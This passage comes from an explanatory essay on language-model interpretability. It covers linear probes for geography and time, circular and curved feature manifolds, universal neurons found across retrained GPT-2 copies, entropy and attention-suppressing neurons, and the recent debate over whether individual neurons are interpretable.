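Marcus was right that simpler methods can recover a good deal of geography. Word2Vec, an older technique, gives each word one fixed vector based on the words that usually appear near it. Liétard, Abdou and Søgaard (2021) found in *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* that Word2Vec often predicted the coordinates of cities and countries better than language models such as BERT and GPT-2. Gurnee and Tegmark replied that the largest of those models had only 345 million parameters.

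Barenholtz's main experiment makes that reply harder to defend because it uses Gurnee and Tegmark's own places and historical figures. Averaging the fixed vectors of the words in each name gave an R² of 0.50 to 0.59 for coordinates and 0.42 to 0.57 for year of death. Vectors for whole Wikipedia articles, each about one particular place or person, reached 0.79 for both coordinates and 0.80 for year of death. On the same names, Llama-2-7B scored about 0.9 for coordinates and 0.82 for year of death.

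Llama-2 was still much more precise about places, with a median error of 758 kilometres against 2,448 for the article vectors. The article vectors also had an advantage, because each is already matched to the right place or person, while Llama-2 has to work out which one a name refers to, and because both the vectors and the place names come from Wikipedia. Barenholtz did not test the 70B model. Even so, the original evidence rested mainly on a high R² on unseen names, and fixed vectors can come close to that R² without processing any text in context.

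It does not follow that the map is an illusion. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, show how a map can arise from word counts. They assume that two words appear together more or less often than chance depending only on how far apart the things they name are:

P_ij = P_i P_j C(d_ij)

Here P_i is the frequency of word i, P_ij is how often words i and j appear near each other, and d_ij is the distance between them in space or time. For months and years, the function C falls off roughly exponentially with distance. Methods like Word2Vec in effect compress a table of these co-occurrences. Karkada and colleagues prove that for words evenly spaced around a loop, the resulting coordinates are waves. A word at position x gets the coordinates cos(πx) and sin(πx), then cos(2πx) and sin(2πx), and so on. The slowest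 waves are the largest, so the two main coordinates of the twelve months trace a circle.

A linear probe can recover x by adding up the waves. For x between −1 and 1,

x = (2/π)(sin πx − ½ sin 2πx + ⅓ sin 3πx − …)

At x = 0.5, one term gives 0.64, three give 0.42 and five give 0.55, so the estimate approaches the right value. A linear probe can therefore succeed even if the model has no single direction for latitude or time. This may also help explain Barenholtz's result with missing continents, because a straight line fitted to one stretch of a wave doesn't fit the next.

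The proofs cover simple word embeddings, but Karkada and colleagues found similar shapes inside large language models. The months still formed a circle when they deleted every co-occurrence between two months, because words such as "ski" and "beach" also carry information about the season. If they are right, compressing superficial statistics produces something like a map, so learning the statistics and learning a map are partly the same thing. Their theory explains why the coordinates exist but doesn't show whether a model uses them.

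### Lines, circles and curves

In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024), Engels, Michaud and colleagues, including Gurnee and Tegmark, had already found circles of this kind and tested whether models use them. They call a feature reducible if some rotation splits it into parts that vary independently, such as latitude and longitude, or into parts that are never active together, such as breeds of dog. A circle is irreducible because neither coordinate makes sense without the other. Such a feature is still linear in the sense that it lies in a flat, low-dimensional subspace, but no single direction captures it.

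They grouped similar SAE latents and found circles for the days of the week and the months in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. To test whether the models use these circles, they gave them prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 correctly. The researchers then moved its representation of the starting day to another day's point on the circle and replaced the rest of the activation with its average. In early layers, this shifted the answer almost as much as swapping in that day's entire activation. GPT-2 got only 8 right, so a model can have the circles and still fail at a task that seems to call for them.

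Engels and colleagues also found that "very early on Monday" moved the representation towards Sunday and "very late" moved it towards Tuesday, which suggested that the circle represented continuous time. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) reproduced the shifts in Llama-3.1-8B but doubt that interpretation. The shifts were at most about 6 degrees, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart, and phrases such as "very rainy" had effects of a similar size. Moving the representation halfway to the next day changed the hour the model predicted for a train by less than 0.02 hours, while an equally large move in another direction changed it by more than an hour.

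Gupta and colleagues conclude that the days-of-the-week circle is seven separate states with nothing meaningful between them. Days of the week are themselves discrete, so the conclusion may not hold for latitude or historical time.

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025), the most detailed study of a curved representation so far, examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku decides where to break lines in text of a fixed width. In one example, the line has room for "tin" but not for "aluminum". The model has to count the characters already in the line, although it receives only tokens.

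After layer 1, a linear probe predicts this count with an R² of 0.985, higher than any score in the Llama-2 study. But when Gurnee and colleagues averaged the model's activations for each count from 1 to 150, the averages formed a twisting curve in about six dimensions rather than a straight line. Ten features from a dictionary method related to SAEs cover the curve, and usually two neighbouring features are active at a time. Gurnee and Tegmark had guessed in 2023 that Llama-2 stores a location similarly, as a combination of the nearest points in a mesh.

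On a straight line, 150 counts would either crowd together or need very large activations at the far end. The extra dimensions allow a curve, which can keep neighbouring counts apart while all of them stay at a similar distance from the origin. A curve also makes it easy to compare the current count with the line's width. Some attention heads rotate the count's curve so that it lines up, slightly offset, with the width's curve, and the match is strongest when the line is nearly full. If each number had only one dimension, the head could only multiply the two, and the product would keep growing.

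The interventions were also more thorough than those on Llama-2. Ablating the six-dimensional subspace greatly increased the loss when the next token was a line break and had little effect otherwise. Substituting a different count within that subspace alone changed whether the model broke the line. T-Tech's *chasing the counting manifold in open llms* describes SAE features in open models that also respond to particular ranges of position.

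Gurnee and colleagues first tried to study line breaking with probes and interventions alone, and made little progress. In hindsight, they had trained the probes to predict the wrong quantities. They found the ones the model represents cleanly only after looking at the dictionary features.

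## Neurons that recur across random seeds

Gurnee's first two papers mostly started from properties that a person had chosen and labelled, such as French text or latitude. In the universal neurons paper, Gurnee and colleagues wanted to find meaningful neurons without choosing the features first, so they looked for neurons that turn up in every retrained copy of a model.

They had two reasons to expect such neurons to be monosemantic. In toy models of superposition, the features that most affect the loss have dedicated neurons, and those features should be the same across copies trained on the same text. A polysemantic neuron is also unlikely to recur by chance, because if each copy groups unrelated features more or less at random, two copies will rarely form the same group.

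### Matching neurons between copies

The researchers took five copies of GPT-2 small and five of GPT-2 medium from an existing replication of GPT-2. Copies of the same size differ in their random seed, the number that fixes a model's starting weights. They ran 100 million tokens from the Pile through the models and, for each size, computed the correlation between every neuron in copy A and every neuron in copies B to E. The correlation is 1 if two neurons always rise and fall together and about 0 if their activations are unrelated. GPT-2 medium has 98,304 neurons, so each pair of copies gives nearly 10 billion correlations.

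With that many candidates, almost any neuron will have a fairly good match somewhere. To find out how good a match to expect without a privileged basis, the researchers multiplied each layer's activations by a random matrix. This replaces the neurons with arbitrary mixtures of them. The excess correlation of neuron i is then

ϱ_i = average over copies B to E of (best match among neurons − best match among mixtures)

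Here is an invented example for one neuron in copy A:

| | B | C | D | E | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best neuron | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| Best mixture | 0.28 | 0.24 | 0.30 | 0.26 | 0.27 |

The excess correlation is 0.86 − 0.27 = 0.59. Gurnee and colleagues called a neuron universal if its excess correlation was above 0.5, so this one counts. If the mixtures had averaged 0.40, the excess would have been 0.46 and the neuron would not have counted, even with equally close matches among the neurons.

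By this standard, 1.23 per cent of neurons are universal in GPT-2 medium, 1.26 per cent in Pythia-160M and 4.16 per cent in GPT-2 small. The preprint and the June 2024 journal version both give these shares, but both also give a count of 1,253 universal neurons for GPT-2 medium, which works out at 1.27 per cent. A neuron that had a close match in one copy usually had one in all of them, and the matches tended to lie at similar depths.

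Gurnee and colleagues say that there is no principled threshold for counting a neuron as universal, and the share that qualifies depends heavily on the threshold chosen. Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025) repeated the measurement on partly trained copies of GPT-2 small in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*. At their last checkpoint, 5.7 per cent of neurons passed a threshold of 0.5, 11.3 per cent passed 0.4, and 2.4 per cent passed 0.6.

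The high share in GPT-2 small surprised Gurnee's team, who suggested that larger models might have fewer universal neurons. Size cannot fully explain the difference, because Pythia-160M has as many layers and neurons as GPT-2 small but a share close to that of the larger GPT-2 medium. The copies had the same architecture and training data, which are the most favourable conditions for finding matches, so models that differ in more than their seed should have fewer neurons in common.

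### Neuron families

Universal neurons tend to have large weights and strongly negative biases. Their input before the nonlinearity is usually negative and occasionally very positive, as one would expect of a neuron that responds to one specific feature. The inputs of most other neurons roughly follow a bell curve.

After inspecting many universal neurons by hand, the researchers wrote several hundred automatic tests, such as whether a token contains a digit. Each test measures how much of the variation in a neuron's activation disappears once one knows the answer. From the results they described a handful of families:

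- Unigram neurons, the most common, fire on one particular word or piece of a word. Most are in the first two layers.
- Alphabet neurons, a subclass of these, fire on a single letter and more weakly on tokens that begin with it. Eighteen of the 26 letters have one.
- Previous-token neurons respond to the token before the current one, for example when it contains a comma.
- Position neurons respond to how far into the text a token is.
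- Syntax neurons respond to grammatical features such as negation, plurals and verb forms.
- Semantic neurons respond to topics and contexts, such as medical abstracts or places in Japan. The context neurons of the sparse-probing paper would belong here.

The researchers had not expected so many near-duplicates. In one model, 105 neurons responded to the marker at the start of a text, where a single neuron with larger output weights might have been enough. Few of the duplicates have identical weights. One possible explanation for the duplication is that each neuron computes the same feature with slightly different errors, which average out. Another is that the neurons share only a frequent feature, and each also responds to its own set of rarer ones. In that case, some universal neurons are polysemantic, but the correlation doesn't show it because frequent features dominate an average over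 100 million tokens.

### Promoting and suppressing tokens

The families describe what makes a neuron fire. The second half of the paper uses the weights to examine what a neuron does once it has fired. After the last layer, the model multiplies the residual stream by the unembedding matrix, W_U, which gives every token in the vocabulary a score called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. Multiplying W_U by a neuron's output vector therefore estimates how much the neuron directly raises or lowers each token's logit, without using any text.

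A prediction neuron greatly raises the logits of a few related tokens and has little effect on most others. One such neuron raises the logits of the whole numbers from 1700 to 2050, which are mostly years. A suppression neuron greatly lowers the logits of a few related tokens, which in the paper's example are tokens that contain an opening bracket. A third type, the partition neuron, divides the vocabulary in two. One partition neuron raises the logits of tokens that begin with a space and lowers the logits of the rest.

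Two standard statistics, kurtosis and skew, are enough to find prediction and suppression neurons automatically. Kurtosis is high when a few values lie far from the rest, and skew shows which side they lie on. Gurnee and colleagues calculated both for every neuron in the five copies of GPT-2 medium and found the same pattern in each copy. Prediction neurons become more common from about halfway through the model, and suppression neurons take over near the very end. The pattern was largely the same in five Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters.

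A model can raise the probability of a group of tokens and then lower it again, which seems odd. Neurons that suppress years even fire much more often when the next token is a year. Gurnee and colleagues think these neurons fire when a year is plausible but uncertain. If so, the model would be combining many imperfect signals for and against a year into one better-calibrated estimate. This fits the finding that several neurons promote and several suppress the same tokens, but the researchers did not test it by removing some of the signals.

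Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026) put kurtosis to another use in *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*. They observe that neurons with one coherent concept have high kurtosis over the vocabulary, and their method, ROTATE, uses this to split a neuron's weights into separate concepts without running the model.

### Entropy neurons

Training penalises large weights in these models, so Gurnee and colleagues looked at the neurons with the largest weights. Most responded only to the start of the text. But neuron 945 in the last layer of GPT-2 medium had the 15th largest weights of any neuron in the model and the smallest direct effect on the logits. A neuron in the last layer can affect only the prediction, so its large weights seemed to serve no purpose.

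Layer normalisation, a step just before the unembedding, explains this. It subtracts the average of the stream's coordinates and divides by their standard deviation, which gives the vector a fixed length. Suppose the centred stream has length 10 and the neuron adds a vector of length 17.3 at right angles to it. The new length is √(10² + 17.3²), or about 20. Layer normalisation then divides by twice as much, so the original part of the stream shrinks by half. If the unembedding maps the added vector to almost nothing, the neuron's only visible effect is to halve every logit.

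For three tokens with logits 2, 1 and 0, the effect is as follows:

| Logit | Probability | Halved logit | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.67 | 1 | 0.51 |
| 1 | 0.24 | 0.5 | 0.31 |
| 0 | 0.09 | 0 | 0.19 |

The order of the tokens stays the same, but the model gives the first one a lower probability. Entropy measures how spread out a set of probabilities is, hence the name "entropy neuron".

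When the researchers forced neuron 945 to higher values, the divisor in the normalisation step rose sharply. Average entropy also rose, while the rank of the correct token hardly changed. The researchers compared neuron 945 with twenty neurons chosen at random from the last two layers, but they excluded neurons with large weights, so the comparison does not show how unusual it is among neurons with similarly large weights. In the layer before neuron 945's, they also found a neuron that writes in nearly the opposite direction and makes the model more confident. They found a similar pair in GPT-2 small.

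Gurnee and colleagues acknowledged that this does not show the model uses the neuron to express uncertainty in ordinary text. In some cases, raising the activation even lowered the entropy. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024), a follow-up by Stolfo, Gurnee and others, found that entropy neurons write to directions that the unembedding effectively ignores.

### Switching off an attention head

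Other neurons act on attention. An attention head divides its attention among the current token and those before it, and the shares must add up to one, so a head must attend to something even when it has nothing useful to contribute. Heads often put nearly all their attention on the marker at the start of the text. The vector that the median head in GPT-2 medium would copy from that marker is about 19 times shorter than the average for other tokens, so attending to the marker does almost nothing.

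Suppose a head gives 0.1 of its attention to the marker, 0.6 to one word and 0.3 to another. If something raises the marker's share to 0.9, the two words get about 0.067 and 0.033. The first word still contributes twice as much as the second, but the head's output shrinks to roughly a ninth of its former size.

Gurnee and colleagues looked for neurons whose output vector would raise a head's attention to the marker. They tested the strongest candidate in layer 4 by removing only its contribution to the input of one head in layer 5. Where the neuron was active, attention to the marker fell and the head's output grew, as they had predicted. They show five more examples of neurons that reduce or increase a head's output. Someone who looked only at the texts that activate such a neuron might never guess its function.

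### When universal neurons form

Nandan and colleagues examined snapshots of the five copies of GPT-2 small taken a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through training. They used 5 million tokens instead of 100 million and compared copy A with one other copy at a time, so their percentages of universal neurons are not strictly comparable with the original ones. They found that 4.7 per cent of neurons were universal at the first snapshot, 5.6 per cent at the second and 5.7 per cent at the third. Most of these neurons must therefore have formed in the first quarter of training. More than 80 per cent of the neurons that were universal at one snapshot were still universal at the next, and in the last two layers more than 90 per cent were.

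Nandan and colleagues also set all the universal neurons to zero and found that the model's predictions changed substantially, with by far the largest effect in the first layer. Setting all the other neurons to zero had little effect. Taken at face value, this would mean that GPT-2 small can do without about 94 per cent of its MLP neurons. They treat this as a sign of how important universal neurons are, but do not offer the explanation that such an extreme result needs.

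### The dispute over the neuron basis

In the preprint, Gurnee and colleagues took the low share of universal neurons as further reason to doubt that single neurons are the right unit for explaining most of what a network does. The journal version leaves that claim out, with good reason, because whether a neuron recurs is a separate question from whether a person can understand it.

A neuron can be easy to interpret without being universal. Suppose copy A has one neuron for words in capitals, while the other copies each have two, one for abbreviations and one for shouted words. If the two kinds of word are equally rare, and each neuron is simply on or off, copy A's neuron has a correlation of only about 0.71 with either of its counterparts. Subtracting a baseline of 0.27 leaves an excess of 0.44, which is too low for the neuron to count as universal. Recurrence does not guarantee interpretability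 either, since copies trained on the same data could develop the same baffling neuron. The families suggest that universal neurons are usually easy to interpret, but the interpretability of the other 95 to 99 per cent has to be tested separately.

Several such tests appeared in 2026, with results more favourable to neurons. Arora and colleagues looked for circuits, small sets of components that are enough to produce a behaviour. They had Llama-3.1-8B choose between singular and plural verbs and replaced everything outside the circuit with its average activation. About 200 neurons were enough to preserve the model's preference almost perfectly, so the neuron circuits were about as sparse as those built from SAE latents. Earlier comparisons had made neurons look much worse, partly because they used the coordinates of the MLP layer's output, which are not a privileged basis and required circuits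 about 100 times larger. A small circuit is easier to study, but its neurons could still be polysemantic.

Researchers at the interpretability company Goodfire addressed that point more directly. Cammarata estimated from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B that roughly 90 per cent of "neuron poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation) have one main job, and about 7 per cent have two related jobs. In 2023, an OpenAI project that Cammarata started found only about 1.7 per cent of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

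Much of the gap could come from better tools and newer models, but some of it depends on what counts as one job. Cammarata describes a neuron that first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who sees only the finished neuron might count two jobs, while someone who knows its history sees one job that grew. Cammarata acknowledges that the 90 per cent figure depends on such choices and on how many weak activations one includes.

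Tigges and colleagues, also at Goodfire, tested whether written descriptions of neurons predict their behaviour. Given a neuron's description, a judge model distinguished passages where the neuron fires from random text with 95 per cent accuracy. The neuron in the 2023 study that seemed to detect paper titles also did well against random text. A harder test used the descriptions to simulate a neuron's strong activations token by token, which reversed 73 per cent of the recoverable damage from ablating it. They concluded that most neurons have a single function or one that clearly dominates, though some are polysemantic.

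Shone and Dunlap, working in Anthropic's Fellows programme, studied what neurons write to the residual stream instead of what activates them. In about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron wrote two unrelated concepts at once. A neuron can still fire on many unrelated inputs, as their "John" neuron does. In their companion article, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), neurons chosen by what activates them and what they write detected harmful text better than keyword search, though usually less well than trained classifiers. These neurons also steered models about as well as trained methods.

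The pseudonymous group inneratom-ai (2026) replied in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*. Tigges and colleagues had measured sparsity in a single model, so the group extended the test to 23 open models with between 270 million and 35 billion parameters. They measured how many neurons each model must keep per token to prevent its loss from rising by more than 2.9 per cent, the figure from the Goodfire study. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest. But the largest has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed per token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The number also rose with size in the other three dense families, though by a factor of only 1.4 in one of them.

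This is a serious problem for anyone who hopes to explain a whole prediction neuron by neuron. It is weaker evidence about whether each neuron is interpretable, since a larger model may use more features for each token. inneratom-ai has announced a separate study of Cammarata's 90 per cent estimate. Its existing figures also make the ablation result of Nandan and colleagues harder to accept. The smallest Gemma model needed more than a third of its neurons on each token, even when the set could change from token to token, while GPT-2 small supposedly needed only a fixed set of 6 per cent.

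None of these main results comes from retesting the early-layer phrase neurons of 2023, which remain the best direct evidence in Gurnee's work that features share neurons. The results concern verb agreement, recall of facts and average loss, not the recognition of phrases such as "social security". The finding that neurons matter most when they fire strongly is relevant, because recognising such a phrase can depend on moderate activations in several neurons at once. But average loss could rise only slightly even if the model failed to recognise many individual phrases.

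*I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons* (Linsefors, 2026) gives theoretical reasons to doubt that such sharing is common. Linsefors expects something like superposition in the residual stream, where the need for compression is much greater, but thinks that also having it in the neurons would create too much interference. Researchers using a recent method for splitting a model's weights into components also found fewer active components in MLP layers than there are neurons. The compound words may be an exception because they interfere with one another unusually little. Researchers could next ablate the three "social security" neurons together, then only their moderate activations, to see whether the model still treats the phrase as a unit.
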